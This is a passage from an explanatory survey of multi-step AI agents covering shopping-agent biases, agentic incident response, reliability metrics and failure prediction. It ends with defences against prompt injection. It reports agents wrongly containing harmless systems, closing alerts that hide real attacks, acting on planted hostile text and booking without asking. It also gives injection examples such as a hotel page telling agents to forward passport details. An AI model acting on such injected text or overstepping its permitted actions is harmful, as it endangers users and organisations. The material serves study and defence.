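GPT-4 simulated the users in InteRecAgent's conversations. Its instructions were to accept only a named target item and to reveal more about that item after each refusal. RecBot's offline tests similarly used GPT-4.1 to simulate users, for up to five rounds. In the hardest version, the simulated user's target item changed in the third round.

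These tests measure how quickly a system finds an item the user already has in mind. Real shoppers often have no such item, might be happy with several, or might give up. In the gift example, the real buyer accepted the tamper. A simulated buyer whose target was a filter-coffee kettle would have refused it and described the kettle, which would have corrected the agent's mistake.

Language models are also poor at predicting what shoppers do. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) cites a benchmark of 31,865 real shopping sessions in which the best model that relied on prompts alone predicted the next action correctly only 11.86% of the time. The models also tended to buy more than the real shoppers. Simulations can find faults cheaply, but they can't show that people will be more satisfied.

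### What influences a shopping agent's choice

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested agents on a mock shopping site, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges to measure the effect of each. The table shows what happens to a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
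| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

A product's position on the page also affected how often agents chose it. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was at the bottom right and about five times as often when it was near the middle of the top row. Telling agents to ignore position made little difference, and the effect persisted when they received a plain text list instead of a page. Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, who ran the study, later presented results for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, and again found that position effects differed between models.

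Other studies found smaller position effects. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), models on average recommended hotels lower on the list 2 to 4 percentage points less often than the first one, but for one model the gap was about 26 points. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared five models with data on human shoppers over 7,000 sessions. Agents inspected more listings than people did and depended less on rank, but were least likely to inspect those in the middle. More reasoning reduced this neglect. The best position for a shop's listing may therefore differ between agents, and buyers can't assume that an agent has considered the whole list fairly.

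#### Wording

Sellers can also influence agents by changing a product's description. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, another model rewrote one product's description after being told not to invent features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying agent. Most rewrites had no significant effect, but one raised its product's share by 23.6 points.

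Buecheler and colleagues measured how much particular phrases are worth. They showed a model two equivalent products, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. If a model chose the product 60% of the time when it cost 12% more and 40% of the time when it cost 18% more, the sentence would be worth about 15% of the price.

Across 113,472 trials, the researchers found large differences in value between phrases that looked equally effective at equal prices. When GPT-4o chose headphones, calling a product a best-seller with over 10,000 customers was worth 12.9% of the price, and "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 19.8%. "Only a few left in stock" was worth 1.6%, although GPT-4o chose the product with that phrase 95% of the time at equal prices. The audio experts' recommendation was worth only about 1.9% on a coffee machine, so the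 model took some account of relevance.

Responding to such a phrase can be reasonable, because a product's popularity can be a sign of quality, but the agents had no way to check whether the claims were true. The values also depend on how sensitive a model is to price. Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, kept choosing some products at more than double the price, which reflects its low sensitivity to price more than the effect of the phrases.

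#### The first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid for an order. The largest version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. A customer's benefit was the value of the order minus the price paid, and an order that didn't meet all of the customer's requirements was worth nothing. Paying $18 for a meal worth $40 to the customer gave a benefit of $22, but if the restaurant lacked the outdoor seating the customer had asked for, the benefit was −$18.

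Agents chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time. The researchers describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering quickly, but in the mildest case, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it chose the first offer 4.5 times as often as the third (60% against 13.3%). These rates don't show how much customers lost, because waiting helps only if a later offer is better.

*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) gives an example of such a loss in which the agent was the seller. Three buyers opened with similar bids, and an untrained agent negotiated only with the highest bidder, who offered $10.50. That buyer could pay up to $25.40, while another could have paid $40.11. An agent trained by reinforcement learning approached all three before choosing.

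Showing agents more search results also made their choices worse. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of results from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 using minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents still contacted only a few businesses. The researchers suggest that longer lists lead agents to contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept their early offers. If so, both the search and choice stages contribute to the problem, and testing only one would miss part of it. A harness could reduce the problem by collecting offers until a deadline, removing those that break a stated limit, and giving the rest to the model together in random order.

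#### When a person makes the final choice

Leaving the choice to a person avoids some of these biases but allows others. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) argues that an assistant can rank the best product first and still lead someone to choose a worse one, because of the alternative it shows next to the best product.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested persuasion on people choosing eBooks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* reports that across the two experiments, with 2,012 participants, an assistant that actively promoted sponsored books got people to choose them much more often than ordinary search placement did. When participants could swap their book for $1, those persuaded by the assistant weren't significantly less likely to keep it, so the study didn't establish that they valued their books less.

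### How recommendations shape the next plan

People can click only on what they see, and recommenders learn from those clicks. This creates a feedback loop in which a recommender's past choices influence its future ones.

Suppose people like two products equally and click on each 10% of the time they see it. By chance, a shop shows product A 600 times and product B 400 times, so A gets 60 clicks and B gets 40. If the shop divides the next 1,000 views in proportion to clicks, A keeps its 60% share even though people like B just as much. If the shop favours the leader more strongly, by using the square of the clicks, A's share rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96% over the next three rounds.

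Dividing clicks by views would show that the products are equally popular, but this works only for products that people have seen. *DUET* describes the resulting fault as sample selection bias, in which the model learns from the few items that passed every stage but has to evaluate thousands that didn't. Engineers also can't use old records to tell how a new candidate generator would perform if it suggests items that the old one never did, a problem that *CASP* (2026) addresses. Deliberately showing people a few items that are less familiar provides some of the missing data, but it makes some recommendations worse.

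Bias can also grow within a single recommendation. Generative recommenders write an item's code piece by piece, and *Bringing Reasoning to Generative Recommendation Through the Lens of Cascaded Ranking* (2026) found that they favour common pieces too much, especially at the second piece compared with the first.

Agents could strengthen the loop. If a shop gives its "Overall Pick" badge to products that sell well, and agents buy products because they have the badge, the agents' purchases will help those products keep it. If many people use the same model, its preferences could also affect sales across the whole shop, and an update could suddenly change those preferences. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* found that model updates can greatly change products' market shares even when the products stay the same.

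However, agents can collect better feedback than clicks provide. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) describes a marketplace that suggests caterers based on past customers' experiences. Agents then talk to one another to check whether a caterer suits the event. Agents also make it easier to gather and summarise customers' experiences.

Tang and colleagues note that an ordinary recommender can't tell which feature of an item someone liked or disliked, which is why the reason behind a response matters. After the coffee lover's birthday, the buyer's purchase history contains a tamper, so the agent may start its next search with espresso equipment. If the shop records only the tamper's return, the agent may look for a better tamper, but if it also records that the sister makes filter coffee, the agent can correct the original mistake.

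## Multi-step agents in cybersecurity incident response

Cybersecurity incident response means finding an attack on an organisation's computers, stopping it and repairing the damage. Agents doing this work face an attacker who can react to them and may have written some of the text they read. A wrong action can also shut down a healthy service.

### How defenders describe the work

NIST used to describe incident response as a cycle of preparation, detection and analysis, containment and recovery, and a review at the end. When it last published that cycle, in 2012, most incidents were over within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, according to NIST's current guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). The guidance divides the response itself into three functions, Detect, Respond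 and Recover, and recommends that teams share lessons as soon as they learn them.

| Part | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Has something unusual happened? | An account signs in from an unknown device |
| Analyse | Is it an attack, and how far has it spread? | Search other logs for the same device |
| Contain | How can we stop it spreading? | Cut a laptop off from the network |
| Remove | What has the attacker left behind? | Delete malware and close stolen accounts |
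| Recover | Is it safe to restore the service? | Reinstall from a clean backup |
| Learn | What should we change? | Require a second proof of identity at login |

During incident response, analysis continues while the team contains the attack, but some steps must happen in a strict order. For example, a team that wipes an infected computer before copying its disk destroys evidence of how the attacker got in.

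### One suspicious login

Sapkota and colleagues describe an incident response system with four agents and an orchestrator. One agent classifies the threat, another searches the logs, a third assesses legal obligations, and a fourth simulates ways to limit the damage. The orchestrator combines their findings and recommends actions to human analysts.

Suppose the traveller from Lisbon has reached Oslo. At 23:40, the employer's monitoring software reports a sign-in to the traveller's work account from an Oslo address on an unknown device.

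The classification agent finds the trip in the calendar and rates the login as probably harmless. The log-search agent finds that the account opened a folder of customer records soon afterwards. The legal agent notes that EU law may give the company 72 hours to notify the data protection authority if an intruder read those records. The containment agent suggests either resetting the password, which could lock the traveller out the night before a meeting, or taking the records system offline, which would stop everyone's work. The orchestrator recommends that an analyst phone the traveller while the log search continues.

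At 23:52, a new log entry shows the same device signing in to the account that runs the company's nightly backups. The traveller has no reason to use that account.

| | Before the new entry | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Likely explanation | The traveller has a new device | An intruder controls the device |
| Log search | The traveller's account | Every account the device has used, and what each one did |
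| Legal question | Did an intruder read the customer records? | Did an intruder read anything in the backups? |
| Containment | Wait for the traveller to answer | End the device's sessions now, and ask a manager about suspending backups |

The orchestrator has to respond to the second login and also revise its explanation of the first. If it still attributed the first login to the traveller using a new device, it might secure the backup account and leave the intruder in the traveller's account. Nelson and colleagues warn that a team checking only the systems it knows were targeted may underestimate an incident and let it continue elsewhere.

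All four agents in Sapkota and colleagues' example start in parallel, but two of them depend on the log search. It identifies the records the intruder opened, which the legal agent needs, and the affected accounts, which the containment agent needs. Both agents therefore have to revise their work whenever the search finds something new.

### What makes the work hard

An attacker may react to a defender, whereas an airline doesn't change its timetable because an agent has looked at it. If the company resets only the traveller's password, the intruder learns that someone has noticed and can carry on from the backup account. Waiting to learn more is also risky. Nelson and colleagues note that some teams let an attacker continue in a closed environment to gather evidence, but warn that the attacker could use the delay to reach other systems.

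The agent also has to read material that the attacker may have written, such as an email, which could contain a false explanation or an instruction aimed at the agent. Fixing the permitted steps in advance limits how much this text can change the agent's actions, but the agent still has to judge whether the explanation is true.

The evidence is usually incomplete. If the logs show no copying of customer records, perhaps nobody copied them, or perhaps that system doesn't log copying. The team may have to act before it can find out, and an action that stops the attacker may also stop the company's own work.

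### What supports the four-agent scenario

Sapkota and colleagues claim that their four-agent design speeds up decisions and reduces false alarms compared with traditional rule-based security systems. Their only reference for this is the paper that introduced AutoGen, a general framework for building systems of agents that talk to one another. That paper isn't a trial of incident response. They also cite it for the claim that agents outperform conventional robots at harvesting apples. They write that companies increasingly deploy systems like the one in the scenario, but in describing it they name no company and give no measurements.

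The design could still be good. Oesch and colleagues, as reported by Lazer and colleagues, argue for giving each agent a single stage of the work or a narrow part of one, because each agent then has fewer actions to choose from and is easier to train, and because the division matches how security teams already work. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes another four-agent system, which breaks the response into a tree of subtasks so that the agents don't lose track of a long investigation. These are reasons to test the design, but they don't show that it makes decisions faster or more accurate.

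### Experiments in which the system only advises

*Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (Drammeh, 2025) compared a single agent with a multi-agent system over 348 trials. The multi-agent system gave "actionable" advice in 100% of its trials, while the single agent did in 1.7%. But every trial used the same incident, a faulty software update that broke a login service, so the study didn't test the response to an attack.

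The "agents" were separate prompts to TinyLlama, a very small model with about one billion parameters. The single agent had to diagnose the fault, propose a fix and assess the risks in one answer. The multi-agent version used three prompts in sequence, one for each job. A third of the trials used estimated times to simulate a person reading dashboards, so the study did not compare the agents with real people.

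Software scored the advice with the formula

quality = 0.4 × validity + 0.3 × specificity + 0.3 × correctness,

and counted anything above 0.5 as actionable. Validity was 1 in every trial, so both systems started with 0.4. Specificity depended on patterns such as version numbers and command names, and correctness on how many words the advice shared with the known solution. The three prompts scored 0.557 and 0.417 on these two measures, for a total of 0.692. The single prompt scored almost zero on both, for a total of 0.403. The reported 80-fold and 140-fold improvements are so large mainly because they divide by numbers close to zero.

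The prompts also differed in ways other than how they split the task. The agent planning a fix was explicitly told to give version numbers, which the scoring rewarded, while the single agent was told only to give specific commands. All 116 multi-agent trials received the same score, although the model's settings allowed its wording to vary. Drammeh takes this as evidence of consistent quality, but a coarse scoring rule could also produce identical scores. The study shows that more focused prompts can help a very small model give specific advice, but not that a team of agents handles attacks better than one capable agent.

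In *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025) used logs from 25 recorded incidents, including ransomware and multi-stage attacks. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 68,000 examples and let it look up current information about threats. Before making a recommendation, the model proposed three candidate actions, simulated what might follow each and chose the one with the shortest predicted recovery time.

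The system tracks whether the team has contained the attack, assessed its scope, preserved evidence, removed the attacker, strengthened the system and restored services. Recovery is complete when the team has done all six. The study measures recovery time in actions, not hours, and counts an action with unnecessary steps as two.

| System | Average recovery "time" | Failed recoveries |
|---|---|---|
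| Small model, full method | 13.46 | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.21 | 3.3% |
| OpenAI o3 | 17.28 | 4.2% |
| Small model without lookahead | 20.87 | 7.8% |
| Small model without the special training | 25.68 | 12.6% |

The full method needed 17% fewer counted actions than Gemini 2.5, the best of the larger models. Without lookahead, the small model did worse than all the larger models, so comparing possible futures mattered a lot here, as it did in the knowledge-graph experiments. A larger model with the same lookahead might do better still.

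Hammar and colleagues also prove a limit on how often the method recommends an action that makes no progress. If each candidate action is useless with probability h, independently of the others, all N candidates are useless with probability h^N. With h = 20% and N = 3, that is 0.8%.

This helps only if the simulation can tell a useful action from a useless one. The proof guarantees that it can when

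δ > 2ηJ(J′ + 1),

where δ is the smallest number of steps that a useful action saves, η is the total error in the model's predicted probabilities, and J and J′ are the longest true and predicted recovery times. If a useful action saves one step and both times are 10, η must be below 1/220, or about 0.0045. Few models are likely to predict an attacker's behaviour that accurately. In the experiment, the share of useless actions fell much more slowly than h^N as the number of candidates grew, and the researchers suggest that the conditions didn't fully hold. They recommend that a person check the actions before anyone carries them out in most cases.

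### Experiments in which the system investigates or sorts alerts

Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) developed the benchmark *ExCyTIn-Bench*, largely at Microsoft, to test whether agents can reconstruct an attack from its logs. They simulated eight attacks on a fictional company, each modelled on a real attack, and collected 57 tables of logs. An agent starts with one alert and has to find a related fact, such as which account the attacker used later. It can query the logs but can't change the company's systems.

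On 589 test questions, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average score, 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.582. Wrong answers can earn partial credit, so Claude's score is not the share of questions it answered correctly. A wrong answer earns 0.4 if it contains the finding one step before the solution, and 0.16 if it contains the finding two steps before. Newer models have since replaced both, so the scores don't show what agents can do now.

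The researchers also tested GPT-4o with different sets of logs. It scored 0.459 with alerts alone, 0.260 with both alerts and raw logs, and 0.213 with raw logs alone. The questions came from the alert tables, which partly explains the high score with alerts alone. But the drop without alerts matters in practice, because a new kind of attack may not trigger any.

Letting GPT-4o try each question up to three times raised its score from 0.354 to 0.563. Having the model criticise its failed attempts before retrying added nothing to this gain, although it helped two smaller models. The retries relied on test software that flagged wrong answers, which an investigator working on a real attack would not have.

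An agent that sorts alerts has more power than one that only investigates, because closing an alert can hide an attack from the people who would have stopped it. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested this in a simulated company with 35 log sources and 26 types of attack. A language model removed 90% of the false positives it reviewed but closed every alert for 31% to 44% of the attacks.

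Suppose 10 of 100 alerts each come from a different attack. At these rates, an analyst would see about 15 alerts instead of 100, and six or seven of them would be real. The list would be far more useful, but it would omit three or four attacks. False explanations in text the attacker controlled made the model miss more attacks. Training didn't reliably solve the problem. In all six runs, reinforcement learning made a small model close more alerts from types of attack it hadn't seen.

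Canale then limited what the model could decide. Ordinary code combined warnings about linked accounts and devices, and sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. The model could close other alerts only if it was highly confident. With these limits and using Gemini 4, the system sent analysts 61% of all attacks, with 5.8 false positives a day. The code alone guaranteed that analysts would see 80% of the attacks that the earlier stages had detected. The model decided the remaining 25 and closed none of them.

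With only 25 cases, the true loss rate could still be as high as 11%, and the model lost four attacks in three new simulations. The whole system detected only 17% of attacks of types that Canale hadn't used to tune it, and, as in a recommender, the last stage can't recover attacks that earlier stages missed.

### Experiments in which agents act

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) put defending agents into working test networks that other agents attacked. Depending on the scenario, the attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time without defenders and 0% to 55% of the time with them.

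In a simulated military network, a defender using Claude Opus 4.6 kept the attacker out of all 15 computers for 48 minutes. In a company network, it tripled the time the attacker needed to break in and reduced the number of compromised computers by 45%. The defenders used the same general instructions everywhere, and the researchers think instructions tailored to the company network would have helped. These figures measure what the attacker achieved, so a defender that disconnected healthy computers could still score well.

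In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) measured those wrong actions directly. In each simulated incident, an attacker started with a deceptive email and worked towards stealing data, while the agent had 15 steps to investigate and respond. The agent could search logs, read emails and alerts, disconnect a computer, block a website and reset an account. Each of four models handled 40 incidents, all with hostile text somewhere in the evidence.

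| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a wrong containment | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 |

Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they often also acted against something harmless. They checked trusted evidence about the target before only 38% to 54% of their containment actions.

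Barnes describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 as partly calibrated because it waited longer and made wrong containments in fewer incidents. But it also left more incidents without any containment. When it did act, it made at least one mistake in 72% of incidents (45/62.5), compared with 70% for DeepSeek, 77% for Gemini and 82.5% for GPT-5.2. Its lower error rate therefore came mostly from acting less often.

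Hostile text that fitted the situation led the models to act on false information in 15% to 25% of cases, while crude instructions rarely worked. The study used late-2025 models and did not compare them with humans. With 40 incidents per model, each error rate is uncertain by roughly 12 to 15 percentage points either way.

The two studies measure opposite kinds of mistake. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* shows that agents can slow or stop an attacker, and Barnes shows that they may interrupt harmless systems while doing so. A useful test would count both kinds of mistake in the same incidents. It should also use more than one network, since *ARENA* (2026) points out that teams test a defending agent in one environment and then rely on it in another. The paper proposes varying the attacker, the network, the agent and the rules separately, so that researchers can tell which change caused a failure.

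None of these experiments involved a working security team handling live incidents. Hammar and colleagues say their main next step is trials with security operators.

### Which actions wait for a person

Nelson and colleagues recommend that an organisation's policy state who may disconnect or shut down its systems. They suggest automating some containment and letting incident handlers choose actions themselves. The table applies their guidance to an agent.

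| Action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Quarantine malware or stop an infected program | Software can act automatically |
| Move a compromised laptop to an isolated network | Software can act automatically |
| Shut down or rebuild a critical service | Senior leaders may have to decide |
| Let an attacker continue in order to watch them | The response team, after consulting lawyers |
| Notify the police or a regulator | Designated staff, with management approval |

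Actions that affect one device are easier to automate than those that affect the whole company. In the Oslo example, the policy could let the agent end the unknown device's sessions immediately but leave a manager to decide whether to suspend the backup account. Suspending it might stop the intruder, but it would leave the company without that night's backup.

Approval takes time, and the guidance doesn't estimate how much. Hammar and colleagues note that a few minutes' delay can let ransomware encrypt files or spread. A simple calculation shows when waiting is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that the target is really compromised, D the cost of interrupting a healthy system, and a the damage an attack does per minute. Acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − p)D from mistaken interruptions. Waiting w minutes has an expected cost of paw, if the person then decides correctly. The two are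 equal when

w = (1 − p)D / (pa).

In Barnes's tests, roughly three in ten containment actions were wrong, so suppose an action has a 70% chance of being right and an attack does €500 of damage per minute. If interrupting a healthy payroll service costs €50,000, the agent should ask a person first, as long as the answer comes within about 43 minutes. If disconnecting a healthy laptop costs €200, the limit is about 10 seconds, so the agent should disconnect it without asking.

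The result depends heavily on p, which the agent may misjudge. People don't always decide correctly either, especially if they have to approve dozens of requests a night. Canale argues that analysts' attention limits a large security team more than computing power does, so each unnecessary approval request takes time away from another alert.

A temporary measure can reduce the harm from waiting. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering how long a containment measure should last, such as an emergency workaround that the team must remove within hours. In the Oslo example, the agent could block the backup account for 15 minutes while it contacts the manager. The policy has to specify in advance whether the block ends or continues if the manager doesn't answer.

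## What splitting tasks does to predictability

A manager who lets an agent block an account for 15 minutes needs some idea of what else it might do. Splitting a task into steps makes some things about a system easier to know in advance and others harder, because "predictable" can refer to at least five questions:

- Will repeated runs give the same outcome?
- Will they take the same path?
- Can someone limit in advance what the system could do?
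- Can anyone tell that a run will fail before it does?
- Can a person follow what happened?

A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. The fixed workflow for flights to Oslo, whose programmer forgot about luggage fees, makes the same mistake by the same path every time a traveller has a suitcase. Its code limits what it can do, and a programmer can read its record in a minute, but nothing warns the traveller that the run is going wrong. The agent that found the flight to Torp usually gets a valid ticket, but by a path nobody listed in advance, and on some runs it may book without asking.

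### The same average, with different consistency

Researchers use pass^k, the chance that k runs of the same task all succeed, to check whether an agent's failures are always on the same tasks. An average success rate doesn't show this. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) attributes the measure to τ-bench, a test of simulated customer service. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p and its runs are independent, pass^k for that task is p^k. The score for a set of tasks is the average of these values.

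Suppose agents A and B both have an average success rate of 80%. Agent A succeeds 80% of the time on every task, while agent B always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

| Runs per task (k) | A: all succeed | A: at least one succeeds | B: either measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 51% | 99.2% | 80% |
| 5 | 33% | 99.97% | 80% |
| 10 | 11% | Almost 100% | 80% |

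B's users can learn which tasks it fails and do those themselves. A's users can't rely on it for any task, but a few retries will solve almost every task if a test can recognise a good result and failed attempts do no harm. A and B are the two extremes, so for any agent that averages 80%, pass^k lies between A's 0.8^k and B's 80%.

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records, and ran each combination of model, harness and effort setting three times per task. Agents passed 42.9% of single attempts. They passed at least once in 59.9% of the sets of three attempts, and all three times in 26.5%. GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest average, scored 62.5%, 75.1% and 48.8% on the same measures.

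If every task had been equally hard for every agent, only 7.9% of the groups would have passed all three times, so agents are much closer to B than to that case. The three rates also imply that when one run of a task succeeded, another run with the same setup succeeded about 74% of the time, and when one failed, about 19% of the time. Retrying after a failure therefore sometimes works, but usually fails again.

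Some of the variation comes from the scoring. An agent passes a ShellBench task only if it meets every requirement, and a language model judges most of the requirements. In the restaurant task, 828 of 846 attempts chose the right restaurant, but only 220 passed. Most of the others failed only because they didn't name the files that supported the choice. A user who only wanted a restaurant recommendation would have found the agents very consistent.

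An agent's overall score can also stay stable while its results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran the model GLM-5.1 five times with the same settings. The model's overall score barely changed, with a mean of 67.3 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.9. Yet of the 32 test cases, it passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and got mixed results on the other 16. A company could therefore rely on the overall score to compare models, but not to predict whether a particular case will work.

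#### Reliability measured separately from accuracy

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) split reliability into four parts: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (the agent's ability to recognise when it is likely to fail) and safety (how often and how badly it breaks rules). They tested 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, on GAIA's web and file questions and on 26 τ-bench tasks, with five runs per task.

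All the models had low outcome consistency, even though the researchers turned off random sampling where a model allowed it. Small rounding differences in the hardware and changes in server load can still alter a model's output. The models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when a request was reworded, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

They also found that overall reliability had improved only slightly over two years, while accuracy had risen much faster. Part of that gap could come from their measure of outcome consistency, which is (2p − 1)² for a task with success rate p. Agent A scores 0.36 on every task and agent B scores 1, although B always fails a fifth of them. A model that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time falls from 1 to 0, although most users would not consider that a decline. The measure captures whether runs agree,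 as intended, but its trend over time is hard to interpret while models are still learning to do the tasks at all.

### The same outcome by different paths

Splitting a task creates more points at which runs can diverge. Suppose an agent makes ten decisions, each between two options, and takes its usual option 95% of the time. Two runs match at any one decision 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), so they match at all ten only 37% of the time. Runs that diverge may still reach the same outcome. For example, an agent can end up with the same booking whether it searches for flights or hotels first.

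Rabanser and colleagues found that across repeated runs, agents chose similar types of action, but the order of those actions varied much more. The amount of computing they used also varied, especially on GAIA. Variation in order matters little for a search, but it complicates an audit, and it can cause harm if an agent pays for the hotel before checking the flight.

Lee tested whether runs that depart from the usual path are more likely to fail. In the data, 22 models each tried 108 tasks three times, using tools such as calendars, email and databases. The model failed all three attempts in 65% of model-task pairs, succeeded in all three in 12.5%, and had mixed results in 22.5%. The mixed pairs allow a comparison between successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task.

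For each task, Lee defined the usual path as the set of tools that more than half of the successful runs used, leaving out runs by related models. A run's score is the number of tools it shares with that set, divided by the number of different tools in the run and the set combined. If the usual tools for a booking are flight search, fare rules and payment, a run that used all three plus a map and email scores 3/5, or 0.6.

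Successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average than failed runs of the same task. The difference was too small to detect in the first half of the run and became clear only towards the end. An unusual tool call also made the next one 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual. The late appearance of the difference is compatible with the finding that decisive errors usually come early, because an agent that searches for the wrong dates uses the same tools as one that searches for the right ones.

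Lee concludes that drifting off the usual path causes failure. The evidence also fits the reverse, since an agent that is already failing may try unusual tools to recover. Lee acknowledges that some other difference between runs could explain both the drift and the failure, and proposes an experiment that would steer agents back to the usual tools.

The practical gain is uncertain too. Lee estimates that restarting the lowest-scoring third of runs three quarters of the way through would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. This estimate assumes that the new runs follow the path as well as successful runs do. Runs in the mixed cases succeeded about 49% of the time overall, so restarts that behaved like ordinary runs would give about half the estimated gain. Restarting would also repeat most of the work.

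### Telling in advance that a run will fail

A monitor that could detect early that a run will fail would save that work. Several research groups have reported monitors that seem to do this, with AUROC scores of 0.85 to 0.94. AUROC is the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how a monitor can score well without using any information about the individual run. An agent tried two software repairs ten times each, and succeeded nine times on one and once on the other. A monitor that rates every run of the harder repair as riskier scores 0.90 over all 20 runs. Among runs of the same repair it scores 0.5, no better than guessing, because it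 gives them all the same rating.

This matters because more than 99.9% of the comparisons behind the usual scores are between different tasks or models. When the researchers compared only runs of the same task by the same model, early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55. For some agents, scores rose later in the run. On one set of runs by Llama 3 models, they rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after 20, but on another set by a newer coding model, they stayed at about 0.5 throughout. In simulations with recorded runs, stopping runs early solved more tasks for the same number of tokens only when the monitor scored roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

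Knowing which tasks are hard is still useful. In the same simulations, using that knowledge to allocate tokens worked better than stopping runs partway.

Shi and Assunção (2026) found a similar result in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, which tested seven models on 500 software repairs. (Assunção worked on both papers.) A score based only on how often other models failed a repair reached 0.92, while monitors that read the run reached about 0.62. Once the researchers knew a repair's difficulty and which model was attempting it, reading the run added nothing measurable.

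The cause of a failure determines the remedy. If the task is too hard, the agent should stop or ask a person. If the model is too weak, a stronger one should take over. The same model should retry only if that particular run went badly. In a pilot with repeated runs, 53% of the variation in outcomes came from the difficulty of the repair and 42% from differences between runs of the same model on the same repair. A retry could therefore fix many bad runs, but the monitors couldn't identify them. The pilot used older Llama models, and the share of variation between runs may be lower for current ones.

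#### Asking the agent how confident it is

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had agents state their confidence at every step of long web searches and other research questions. At the end of a run, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal they tested, including stated confidence, exceeded 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70.

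Li and colleagues attribute this to agents often changing direction. On BrowseComp, whose questions ask for obscure facts, agents dropped a line of search at least once in 87% of runs, and 8.5 times per run on average. An agent's confidence that it will find a direct flight to Oslo is a poor guide to the outcome if it later gives up on that airport and tries Torp. Li and colleagues therefore recommend checking confidence at the end of a run and retrying if it is low. That works for research questions, which change nothing outside the system, but an agent booking a trip may already have paid for a hotel by then.

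The 0.85 also comes from comparing runs on different questions, so some of it may reflect how hard the questions were. And confidence is not always this informative. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested agents on reproducing the results of scientific papers. The agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32.1%, and no agent's confidence separated its successes from its failures better than guessing. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models' confidence matches their average success rate more closely than older models' does, but on GAIA it did not separate right answers from wrong ones any better.

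### Limiting what a run can do

A designer can rule out some events in a run even if nobody can foresee how it will end. Splitting the task helps because the designer can give each part only the tools it needs.

The main threat is prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in text the agent will read. A hotel's web page might contain a line telling agents to forward the traveller's passport details. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can reliably resist such attacks. They propose designs that prevent injected text from triggering a harmful action even if it misleads the model.

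One of these is plan-then-execute. The model writes a fixed list of tool calls before it reads anything from outside, and the harness then allows only those calls. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan has two steps:

1. Read today's calendar.
2. Send an email to the boss's address, with the text still to be filled in.

A hostile calendar entry can't add a third step or change the recipient. An unrestricted agent with ten tools and five steps has 100,000 possible tool sequences, and the plan reduces them to one. But the entry can still change the email's text, so the boss might receive a false schedule or an insult. The plan also gives no protection if the user's own request contained the hostile text, for example because they pasted it from a website.

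The 2025 guide *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* adds that software can check the plan against security rules before anything runs. It lists predictability as one of the design's benefits. The actions are predictable, but the results may not be, since an agent may choose different hotels on two runs of the same plan.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe looser and stricter designs. The table compares some of them with an unrestricted agent.

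| Design | How it works | What hostile text can still change |
|---|---|---|
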